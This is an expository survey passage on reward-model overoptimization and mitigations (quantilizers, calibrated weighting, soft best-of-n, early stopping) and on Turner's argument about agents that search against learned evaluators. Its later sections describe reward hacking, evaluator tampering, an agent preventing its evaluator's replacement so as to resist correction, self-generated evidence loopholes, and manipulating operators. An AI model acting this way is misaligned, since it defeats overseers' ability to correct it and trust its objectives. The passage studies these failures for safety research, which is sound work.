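Training several large reward models is expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need only one, together with a small network that measures how unusual an answer is. They reverse a technique from reinforcement learning in which a program earns a bonus for reaching states where its predictions are poor, which encourages it to explore. Their method, called caution, turns the bonus into a penalty:

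1. The language model writes answers to a set of ordinary prompts. These need no labels.
2. A frozen reward model reads each answer, and the program records the activity T of one of its internal layers.
3. A small predictor network learns to reproduce this activity from the prompt and answer. Its output is P.
4. At test time, the program picks the answer with the highest value of r̂ − λ‖P − T‖², where r̂ is the reward model's score.

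The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate on others, so a large prediction error indicates that the answer is unfamiliar. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the score.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote up to 512 answers per problem. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, the school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues. The other two sets are harder, and BigBench-Hard isn't mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

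| Problems | Reward model | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the decline in all three. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper reports a gain of 15.5%, but this is the relative gain from the reward model's accuracy at n = 512 to the new method's peak. Yu and colleagues also describe accuracy as rising steadily with n, although it fell by 1.5 points from its peak.

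The results for the penalty alone, in the middle column, are harder to interpret. The penalty ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer, yet it beat the reward model on every set and beat the combination on the two harder ones. This reward model was therefore unreliable on unfamiliar problems, and ignoring its score gave the best results there. Picking typical answers works when the language model's typical answer is right, which may not be true on other tasks.

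Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty detected that the answer didn't end in the required format. In a second example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

The prediction target mattered a lot. When it was a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's own layer, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of caution. Larger predictors halved the prediction error, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the activity for unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

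Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism limits how far the whole distribution of answers can move, regardless of why an answer is rare. Caution instead lowers the scores of individual answers. It can therefore accept a rare answer whose internal features look normal, but it can also accept a wrong answer for the same reason.

### Carrying error bounds through a plan

In a plan with several steps, uncertainty about one predicted state affects every state after it. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much this could change the estimated value. Their method tracks a box instead of a single predicted state. The box gives the lowest and highest possible value for each variable. At each step, the method finds every action that could be best somewhere in the box, then calculates a new box that contains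 all the resulting states. It also records the lowest and highest possible reward. At the end, it has an upper and lower limit for the plan's value, and the gap u between them measures the uncertainty.

The program uses these gaps to weight the targets that train its value function. It computes one target from the observed reward and next state, and others by using the model to look further ahead. It then averages the targets with weights proportional to exp(−u/τ), where u is a target's gap and is 0 for the first target. With τ = 10, a target with a gap of 30 gets 5% of the first target's weight.

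Talvitie and colleagues tested this on a hallway task called Go-Right. The agent gets a reward of -1 for each step to the right, and it can win a prize at the end if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness. Two prize lights turn on if it wins. Their deliberately limited model can't predict the status light, so it gives each prize light a one-in-three chance of turning on. Planning with this model as if it were accurate kept the agent from ever learning to go right.

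Simulating many random outcomes and measuring their variance worked well with two prize lights, where the model assigned the prize a probability of 1/9. With ten lights, the task was the same, but that probability fell to 1/59,049. Even 40 simulations almost never included the prize, so the estimated variance was small and the agent did worse than one that didn't plan at all. The box includes the prize as long as it is possible under the model, however low its probability, and its results were the same with two lights as with ten.

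The results were less clear with learned models. With decision trees, the box method still beat learning without planning on the ten-light task, where the simulation methods failed. With neural networks, its advantage was smaller because the limits loosened at every layer. On Acrobot, a swinging robot arm, it prevented the losses caused by trusting the model fully, but mostly did no better than learning without planning.

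Boxes are often too wide because they treat every variable as independent. If two variables both lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, their difference is 0, but the box allows anything from −1 to 1. Some boxes are too narrow because the program learns the limits from data that may not include the extremes. The method also covers only uncertainty about which state a plan will reach. If the evaluator overrates every state in the box by the same amount, the gap stays the same and the program does not correct the error.

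### Errors that look reliable, and good options that don't

Each of these corrections needs some information about where the evaluator is wrong. Shrinkage requires an estimate of how large the errors are, ensembles help only when their members disagree, and caution helps only when bad answers look unusual. None of them detects an error that all the evaluators make on a familiar option. For example, if people who label answers tend to prefer confident ones, a reward model may overrate confident mistakes. Confident mistakes are common in its training data, so they don't look unusual, and other reward models trained on the same labels would probably overrate them too.

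Pessimism also makes a planner reject good options. Suppose the unfamiliar option is worth 2 and the familiar one is worth 1, and five evaluators score the unfamiliar option with independent errors. A planner that uses the average of their scores chooses the better option 99% of the time. The lowest of the five scores averages 0.84, so a planner that uses the minimum rejects the better option 58% of the time. Using the minimum is sensible if unfamiliar options are usually bad or a bad choice could do serious damage, but it is a drawback if the aim is to improve on the reference policy. A program that learns from its own experience keeps missing good options this way, because it never tries the ones it rejects.

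## Limiting how hard the search selects

A planner can also keep the evaluator's scores unchanged and select less strongly on them. This requires an estimate of how much harm the errors could do, but not of which scores are wrong. When the evaluator is accurate, the weaker search loses some of the benefit of selecting on its scores.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a planner of this kind in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n, which picks at random from the top n/M answers, is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

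Taylor was concerned with goals that leave out something people care about. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a program that maximizes its stock-market winnings has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Human traders rarely do anything that would cause a crash, which limits how often a quantilizer can pick such an action, however well the action scores.

The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Inside the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q, and outside it Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

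Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost of a 10% quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody can write the cost function down. No other planner with this guarantee has a higher expected score. To guarantee the bound for every possible cost function, a planner must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q, its base probability divided by q, because all the cost might fall on that one action. A planner maximizes its expected score under this cap by giving the top-scored actions as much probability as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

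For example, suppose a planner's options have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The scores are correct except for one option in 10,000, a disaster that the evaluator overrates by 50. The average overrating under the base distribution is then 0.005. In the worst case, the disasters all have the highest scores.

| Fraction q | Expected score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
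| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 50 | −49.0 |

If k is the average cost under the base distribution, the best fraction in this example is √(2k), or 10%. A developer who believed disasters were 100 times rarer than they are would choose 1%, which guarantees no more than imitation does.

The guarantee also fails if the evaluator can underrate options by large amounts. Suppose it overrates half of the ordinary actions by 100 and underrates the other half by 100. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the overrated half, and then every action it picks would be worth 100 less than its rating. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, only imitating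 the base distribution has any guarantee.

Repeated choices also weaken the limit, as in any search that selects at every step. Choosing from the top 10% ten times can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms, one for each choice, it still rises at most tenfold. But if harm comes from a combination of actions, the limit for a single choice gives almost no protection. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans would restore the limit, but would require sampling and ranking whole plans.

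Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the human-played episodes that scored highest under a flawed reward. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a program that maximized this reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopper, when imitating the top 1% of episodes (q = 0.01), and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. One likely reason for the poor pinball result is that only 380 games were recorded, so the top 10% contained just 38 to learn from.

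### A limit based on the spread of the errors

A quantilizer needs a limit on the average cost. Bakshi and Bose instead start from the spread of the evaluator's errors across the plans a robot is comparing. Let plan i have true return Jᵢ, score Ĵᵢ and error eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ. The planner gives it a weight wᵢ, where 1 is an equal share, so the weights average 1. The estimated gain from selection is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Ĵᵢ, and the true gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Jᵢ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

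estimated gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē)

where ē is the average error. It can be subtracted freely because wᵢ − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

estimated gain − true gain ≤ σₑ · √χ²

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors, and χ² is the average of (wᵢ − 1)², without the factor of one half in Huang and colleagues' definition. The two sides are equal when the evaluator overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, so no smaller limit holds for all errors with this standard deviation. Light-tailed errors would allow a limit based on √KL, which grows more slowly, but that limit would not hold for heavy-tailed errors.

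A planner that puts all its weight on the best of N plans has √χ² = √(N − 1). The next table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Plans N | Estimated gain of the top plan | Largest possible overestimate | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.39 | −0.36 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.10 | −1.33 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 12.8 | −9.9 |

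As the number of plans N grows, the top score grows only as √(2 log N), while the possible error on the plan that the search picks grows as √N. A single large error affects the overall spread less when there are more plans, so the same spread allows a larger error on that plan.

### When to stop selecting

The planner should move away from equal weights only while each extra unit of distance √χ² raises the estimated gain by more than σₑ. The best weights for a given distance are the ones Huang and colleagues use for pessimistic sampling, max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ), where c makes them average 1. At temperature λ, one more unit of distance adds λ√χ² to the estimated gain. This gives the rule

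λ√χ² = σₑ

which the planner can check from its own weights.

At high temperatures, before any weight reaches zero, λ√χ² equals the standard deviation of the scores. If σₑ is at least that large, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain over equal weights, because the plans might all be equally good, with every difference between their scores due to error.

In practice nobody knows σₑ. The disagreement within an ensemble of five evaluators was too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because evaluators trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose therefore use the correlation ρ that they estimate from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, and set

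σₑ = √(1 − ρ²) × standard deviation of the scores

If the evaluator orders 70 of the 100 pairs correctly, ρ is about 0.59 and the error spread is 81% of the score spread. If ρ is zero or negative, the planner doesn't search and gives every plan the same weight.

With σₑ = 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the rule spreads the weight over roughly the top three-quarters of the plans and guarantees a gain of 0.14. This caution gives up much of the possible gain when the errors are harmless. If they were normally distributed and independent of the true returns, the rule would gain 0.32 on average, while always picking the highest-scoring of 256 plans would gain 1.02.

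Tests on individual states showed the same trade-off. When the rule used the true error spread, selection didn't lower the true return at any of 2,042 states and raised it by 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations on average. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

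### Remedies compared on the robot tasks

Bakshi and Bose compared this rule with several other remedies on the tasks where their planner had exploited its evaluator. The cautious ensemble scores each plan by the average of five evaluators minus one standard deviation. The table gives true returns.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
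|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search, one evaluator | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Hard search, χ² weights on the average of five | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
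| χ² weights, calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With synthetic labels, the calibrated rule kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task and 86% on the plate task, and it succeeded in every run. With the human labels, the rule turned search off for all five calibration sets. Bakshi and Bose call the rule the safest remedy they tested, but it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper and did no better than equal weights on the drawer and plate tasks. This is partly because its guarantee compares the selected plans with the average noisy proposal, and adding the noise had already made the plans worse.

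The rule also lost some of the benefit of search on tasks where search helped. These included the window task and HalfCheetah, where the rule scored 357, compared with 521 for the automatic temperature.

The cautious ensemble helped a lot on the drawer task with synthetic labels and hardly at all elsewhere. On that task, hard search led the arm to unfamiliar states that the evaluators overrated by different amounts, so subtracting the disagreement lowered those states' scores. On the plate task and with human labels, the evaluators mostly agreed on the wrong plans, so there was little disagreement to subtract. χ² weights seem to help mainly because they move the planner a shorter distance, since at the same √KL they gave about the same true return as ordinary exponential weights.

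The calibration depends on who ranks the pairs. In the table, a program ranked them by true return. When one of the two authors ranked 100 pairs for an evaluator trained on his own labels, the planner relied on the evaluator too much and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, with a return of 574. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer every time, with a return of 845. Random mistakes in the rankings make the rule limit the search more, but mistakes that the ranker shares with the evaluator make it limit the search less.

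Shared bias may not explain all of this failure. The first author had judged many pairs to be ties, and correcting his estimate for those ties raised the return to 822, with success in all 10 runs.

### Labelling the planner's own episodes

With 500 drawer labels, taking half of them from the planner's own episodes raised the hard-search return from 504 to 834. Bakshi and Bose generated those episodes by running the planner with an evaluator trained on the other 250 labels. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, the best result with 500 labels. This was above the cloned policy's 898 and about as high as the return with 2,000 ordinary labels.

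The paper also derives why labelling the planner's own episodes should help when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The number of labels needed to guarantee a gain from search grows in proportion to the ratio of the variation in the planner's proposals to the variation in the labelled segments. Adding labels from the planner's own episodes reduces that ratio.

The improvement is large, but it comes from a single simulated task with synthetic labels. Collecting such labels also requires letting the planner act on a flawed evaluator first, which does little harm in a simulator but could damage a real robot.

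### Soft best-of-n

For language models, the simplest way to weaken selection is to use fewer samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead adds a temperature, λ. The program draws n answers and returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(scoreᵢ/λ). MPPI uses the same weights, but to average its candidates instead of picking one. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-n. With λ fixed, increasing n strengthens selection only up to a limit, because the result approaches the policy that maximizes expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

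*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied the method to networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates per choice. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of runs. Some temperatures raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

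*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for choosing λ. It needs a sample of answers with both the reward model's score and the true value, which might come from a stronger but slower model. HedgeTune converts each score to a percentile u and looks for the λ at which u and the true value have zero covariance among the answers the search would return. As with Bakshi and Bose's robot plans, harder selection helps only while this covariance is positive.

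The same method can choose n for ordinary best-of-n. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile, except that the top 1% are worthless. The expected value of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

which peaks at 0.81 for n of 9 or 10 and falls to 0.36 at n = 100. Soft best-of-n with many samples and the best λ also reaches 0.81. In this example its advantage is only that it can repair a value of n that is too large.

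Khalaf and colleagues found the same in experiments. In one, they reversed the order of the top-scored 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Soft best-of-n with the best λ then beat best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onward. In another, with trained reward models and 800 prompts, tuning either λ or n avoided the decline. When the reward model was wrong throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

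HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the expected true value has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers with scores between the 50th and 99th percentiles are worth 1, as are those in the top 0.01%, and all others are worth 0. The expected value of best-of-n then rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.90 at n = 10, falls to 0.10 at n = 1,000 and rises to over 0.99 at n = 100,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if the true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, HedgeTune could stop at the wrong turning point.

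Another proposed method, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of samples to one plus a random Poisson variable. It needs only one setting. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected score.

### Stopping training early

Training a policy with reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, and developers can stop before it goes too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so the true reward and the learned one are both directions in the space of such lists. If the angle between them is below 90°, the first steps of training towards the learned reward also raise the true return. But frequencies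 can't be negative, so training eventually reaches a boundary and has to change direction, which may lower the true return.

Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ away from the learned one, and training is now moving at an angle φ to the learned reward. In the worst case, the true reward is at an angle φ + θ to the direction of movement, and its return falls if this exceeds 90°. That happens when cos φ < sin θ, so training should stop once

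(gain in learned return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the learned reward vector, leaving out any part that affects all policies equally. For θ = 30°, training stops when each unit of movement gains less than half of the largest possible amount. This is the same rule as Bakshi and Bose's. A correlation ρ is the cosine of an angle, so their factor √(1 − ρ²) is its sine.

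Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and random graphs of up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true return eventually dropped in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. In most experiments there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Estimating the frequencies also takes a lot of computation in larger problems.

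### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | If the evaluator is good |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A base distribution with a known limit on its average cost | Loses the same amount of search however good the evaluator is |
| Calibrated χ² weights | Independent rankings of the planner's own proposals | Loses little if the rankings show that it is good |
| Tuned soft best-of-n | True values for a sample of answers | Becomes ordinary best-of-n |
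| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between the rewards | Loses less when the limit is small |

Suppose the evaluator is perfect and the options' true values have a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best of 256 options gains 2.83, while a 10% quantilizer gains 1.75. The calibrated rule would also gain 2.83 if the person's rankings of all 100 pairs agreed with the evaluator's, but only about 2.2 if the person ranked five pairs wrong.

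The last three methods can adapt to a good evaluator, but they lose their protection if the information they use makes the evaluator look better than it is. If the angle θ is set too small, early stopping may do no better in the worst case than training without it. Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In the earlier example, where one answer in 10,000 was worthless but had the top score, a calibration sample of 1,000 answers would contain no such answer 90% of the time. HedgeTune would then recommend the hardest possible selection, and best-of-10,000 would have an expected value of 0.33 instead of the 0.88 available at n = 100.

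A quantilizer doesn't need examples of the evaluator's rare errors, but someone still has to know that those errors do little harm on average under the base distribution. A long record of people acting in similar situations can show this, but no such record exists for actions that nobody has tried.

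## What this implies for agents guided by learned values

Some AI safety researchers expect future agents to plan long courses of action in the world the way today's planners choose moves or answers, by searching for whatever a learned evaluator rates highly. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) and related essays, Alex Turner argues against building such agents. He contends that such an agent is in effect searching for inputs that fool its evaluator, whatever the evaluator is supposed to measure.

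### Turner's argument

Turner's usual example is an agent for producing diamonds. One part of the agent proposes plans, and an evaluator estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield, perhaps by predicting what a very intelligent person would conclude after studying it. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses plans only for their ratings.
2. Long plans can combine actions in so many ways that some useless plans get higher ratings than any plan that makes diamonds.
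3. A capable enough search finds some of these useless plans.
4. Nobody can build an evaluator that rates all of them correctly.

If all four hold, a capable enough agent will carry out a plan that scores extremely well but produces few or no diamonds. For example, if the evaluator simulates a person's judgement, the plan might contain a text so persuasive that the simulated person gives the plan the highest possible rating.

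Choosing a simpler goal doesn't help, because an agent whose goal is to pick five flowers would still have to rate every plan it came across. One exception is an evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan its designers have written out and 0 to everything else. Search can't exploit that evaluator or use it to discover anything new.

Turner compares a child whose goal is to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard with a child whose goal is to work hard. They behave alike at first. Then the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves the teacher, so he studies less and spends more time near the gym. The second child has no reason to do this, because his mother's overrating doesn't help him work hard.

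The third premise depends on how the agent searches. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If one plan in a trillion is useless but top-rated, there are 100 million such plans. An agent that compared a thousand random plans would still almost certainly miss them all, but a search that follows the ratings step by step could reach one much sooner.

### Can a planner avoid comparing plans?

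The main objection is that any capable planner has to compare plans by some score. An agent that can't copy existing behaviour or learn from the results of millions of games has little else to guide its choice. Considering only two or three plans doesn't avoid the problem, because if those plans are any good, whatever generated them has already done most of the selecting.

Turner accepts that planning involves scores but objects to making a high score the agent's goal. In the alternative he sketches, the agent generates five changes to its current plan, predicts the consequences of each, and accepts the first change that increases the predicted number of diamonds. It can also plan how to search, rejecting any method it expects to produce mistaken plans.

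This loop still selects for errors. Suppose each change alters the plan's true value by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and alters the evaluator's error by an independent amount of the same kind. An accepted change raises the score by 1.13 on average, and half of that is an improvement in true value. After 20 accepted changes, the true value and the error have each risen by an average of 11.3. If the plan's true value can't change any further, each accepted change adds an average of 0.80 to the error. A short search of this kind does much less damage than an exhaustive one, but the damage is of the same kind.

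Another objection concerns the fourth premise. An evaluator only has to rate correctly the plans that this agent can find, not every conceivable plan. It could also examine the reasoning behind a plan. If a plan ends with running 10,000 lines of code, for example, the evaluator could read the reasoning that led the agent to write them. And it could reject any plan that would make the agent more capable without improving the evaluator to match. Turner doubts that an evaluator could keep up with the agent. Checking a plan is usually easier than devising one, but he thinks this advantage disappears when the agent devises plans specifically to get past the check.

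Instilling the right goal directly is also difficult. If trainers reward an agent for holding a photograph of diamonds up to a camera because they mistake it for real diamonds, they may train an agent that makes photographs. A child who learns to value difficult work, rather than working hard at school, might enrol in harder courses and get worse grades. Turner replies that a goal only has to be roughly right. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds. That is a good answer for small differences between goals, but an agent that makes photographs produces no diamonds. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether it is easier in practice to build an evaluator that withstands the agent's search or to train an agent without a serious error in its goal.

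### Three ways to use an evaluator

An output-maximizing agent predicts what its evaluator would output after each plan and picks the plan with the highest predicted output. An outcome-scoring agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores that prediction with its current evaluator. A reward-trained policy follows habits shaped by past rewards and doesn't use an evaluator when it acts.

Suppose the diamond agent's evaluator is a counting device that mistakes clear quartz for diamond.

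| Plan | Diamonds made | Reading on the device afterwards | Present evaluator's score for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine diamonds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewire the device | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Make clear quartz | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The output-maximizing agent rewires the device, and the outcome-scoring agent makes quartz. A policy that has only earned rewards for mining diamonds will probably mine diamonds. But if it had come across quartz during training, the device would have given it five times the reward, and it would probably have learned to make quartz.

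Daniel Dewey proposed outcome scoring in 2011, in a design called an observation-utility maximizer. This design removes the incentive for wireheading, or taking control of one's own reward signal. The agent uses its current device to score futures in which the device has been rewired, so rewiring gains it nothing. But the mistake about quartz remains. Turner's argument is about mistakes of this kind, not tampering, and he explicitly applies it to agents that directly score possible futures with their evaluator.

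Everitt and Hutter (2018) list delusion boxes, misspecified rewards and distribution shift alongside wireheading as sources of misalignment, and propose remedies for each. A delusion box feeds the agent false observations, for example by placing a photograph in front of its camera. An agent that scores outcomes can still be deceived by one if its evaluator scores only what the camera will show. The quartz error comes from a misspecified reward. Distribution shift could produce the same error if the device had been accurate on the stones used to test it but failed on new ones.

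| Failure | Output-maximizing agent | Outcome-scoring agent | Reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the evaluator | Scores highly | Gains nothing by itself | Possible if training rewarded it |
| False observations | Score highly | Score highly if the evaluator sees only observations | Possible if training rewarded them |
| Overrated plans | Search selects them | Search selects them | No search for them, but training may have rewarded them |
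| Wrong goal | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A reward-trained policy does not search against the evaluator while it acts, but training can still teach it to exploit the evaluator. For example, DeepSeek-AI's language model learned to exploit a process reward model during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, describes when a main system is likely to exploit a helper model. The risk is higher if the helper supplies the main system's training signal, if the main system has situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances), or if more computing power is available for finding an exploit. The risk is lower if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool for inspecting the main system's internal workings.

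### Goals that the agent can influence

An agent that scores every future with its present evaluator can resist correction. If the designers replace the faulty device, the agent will go back to mining and produce 100 diamonds. The old device scores that future at 100 and a future full of quartz at 500, so a plan that prevents the replacement gets the higher score.

Dewey's value learner reduces this problem by remaining uncertain about its goal. It assigns a probability to each of several utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes, and updates those probabilities as it acts and observes. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the learner weights each possible future by the chance of bringing it about, and scores that future with the utility functions, weighted by the probabilities they would have if that future occurred. The post's example is a drone that must deliver a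 sandwich to a person who may be at home or at work.

Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and phoning the person first subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to either place is worth 0.5 on average, and phoning first is worth 0.9. If the drone scored every possible future using its current 50/50 probabilities, it would still value either destination at 0.5 after the call, so it would value phoning at 0.4 and never phone.

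Using the later probabilities fixes this but can open a loophole. If the drone treats any message that reads "at work" as proof, including one it sends itself, it can send the message, fly to the office and expect a value of 1.0, even though its real chance of success is still 50%. To close the loophole, the probabilities the drone expects to hold after any action must average out to its present ones. A phone call that gets a truthful answer meets this condition, because it moves the probability of "at work" to 100% half the time and to 0% the other half. The drone's own message fails it, because it always moves the probability to 100%.

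The loophole is harder to close when the evidence comes from a person the agent can influence. *Embedded Agency* criticizes traditional models of rational action for treating an agent as separate from its environment. A real agent shares a world with its evaluator and the people it is supposed to serve. If its goal is to give its operator what she wants, it might persuade her to want something easier to provide. Scoring outcomes by her present wishes would prevent this, but would also make the agent ignore her if she changed her mind for good reasons. The agent needs what Demski calls a stable pointer to value, a goal that keeps referring to what the person values even though all the evidence about those values is fallible and open to influence.

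### Whether an agent could correct itself

An agent that can reason about its own planning might notice that very wide searches lead to disappointing plans. Turner expects a capable agent whose goal is to make diamonds to avoid such searches, because it would predict that they lead to fewer diamonds. An agent whose goal is to get high ratings has no reason to avoid them, since a plan that fools the evaluator achieves its goal.

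The diamond agent would need to know how often its evaluator goes badly wrong on the plans a search would reach. In the earlier example, one answer in 10,000 was worthless but had the top score. An agent that knew this rate could limit its search to about 100 candidates and lose very little, without knowing which answers were worthless. But to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, it would have to check about 30,000 random answers against their true values.

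Checking the evaluator against others trained on the same labels isn't enough, because they share many of its errors. Bayesian correction also needs outside evidence to set its prior.

Good intentions don't prevent large mistakes. A child who sincerely wants to work harder might read a popular book on neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain. He badly overestimates how good the plan is, even though he isn't trying to deceive himself. The more unusual ideas he considers, the more likely he is to come across one that he overestimates this badly.

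A misspecified goal is a different problem, because from the agent's point of view it isn't an estimation error. Suppose training has left the diamond agent with the goal of making clear, hard stones. It rates a plan to make 500 quartz stones at 500, carries out the plan and counts 500 stones. Its estimate was exactly right, and no record of its past predictions would reveal a problem. The designers, who wanted diamonds, see an error of 500:

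score − intended value = (score − value under the agent's own goal) + (value under the agent's own goal − intended value)

Comparing predictions with results can reduce only the first bracket, which is already 0 here. The second bracket is 500, and a more accurate agent would just make quartz more efficiently. This failure can happen without the optimizer's curse, though extremal Goodhart can make it worse as the agent becomes able to produce outcomes unlike any in its training. The agent could discover the error only if it treated its present goal as a fallible estimate of what the designers want, as Dewey's value learner does. It would then have a reason to ask them about quartz.

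### Learned values that guide thinking

A value function can also score ideas while the agent is still forming a plan. In one model of AI based on the human brain, a learned value function scores each thought, and the agent develops those that score well and drops the others. If the idea of winning a game has a high value, so do ideas that the agent expects to lead to a win. If such an agent discovers that some action would increase its reward signal, it isn't drawn to that action unless the value function has also learned to rate reward itself highly.

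People debating Turner's argument often conflate two claims that this model separates. Nearly every planner contains something that ranks its plans, but far fewer have a world model that includes their own evaluator and make plans aimed at getting it to report a high score. A person who cares only about feeling good is an example of the second type.

An agent can exploit its evaluator's errors using only the evaluator's ranking of options. The simulated robot arm that lifted its hand into an overrated corner did so without any representation of its evaluator. An agent that had one could look for weaknesses deliberately, which would probably be faster.

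On this view, an evaluator is most likely to fail badly when people specify it directly, it scores plans only by their consequences, and the agent searches through very unusual plans. It should do better if it keeps learning as the agent's range of plans grows and also penalizes plans for suspicious features. Some results in robotics and language models fit this. Labelling the planner's own episodes greatly improved hard search on the drawer task, and penalizing unfamiliar answers reduced the decline under best-of-n. But KataGo's evaluator learned alongside its search for years and still misjudged cyclic groups, because self-play rarely tested them.

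### What existing planners can test

Existing planners provide small-scale evidence for the second and third premises. Bakshi and Bose's planner compared only 256 plans per step, yet with human labels it found so many overrated plans that it never opened the drawer in any run. However, the evaluators were small networks and the plans were short. The experiments also provide little evidence about tampering, because neither these robots nor the language models that answered mathematics problems could alter their evaluator or persuade the people behind it.

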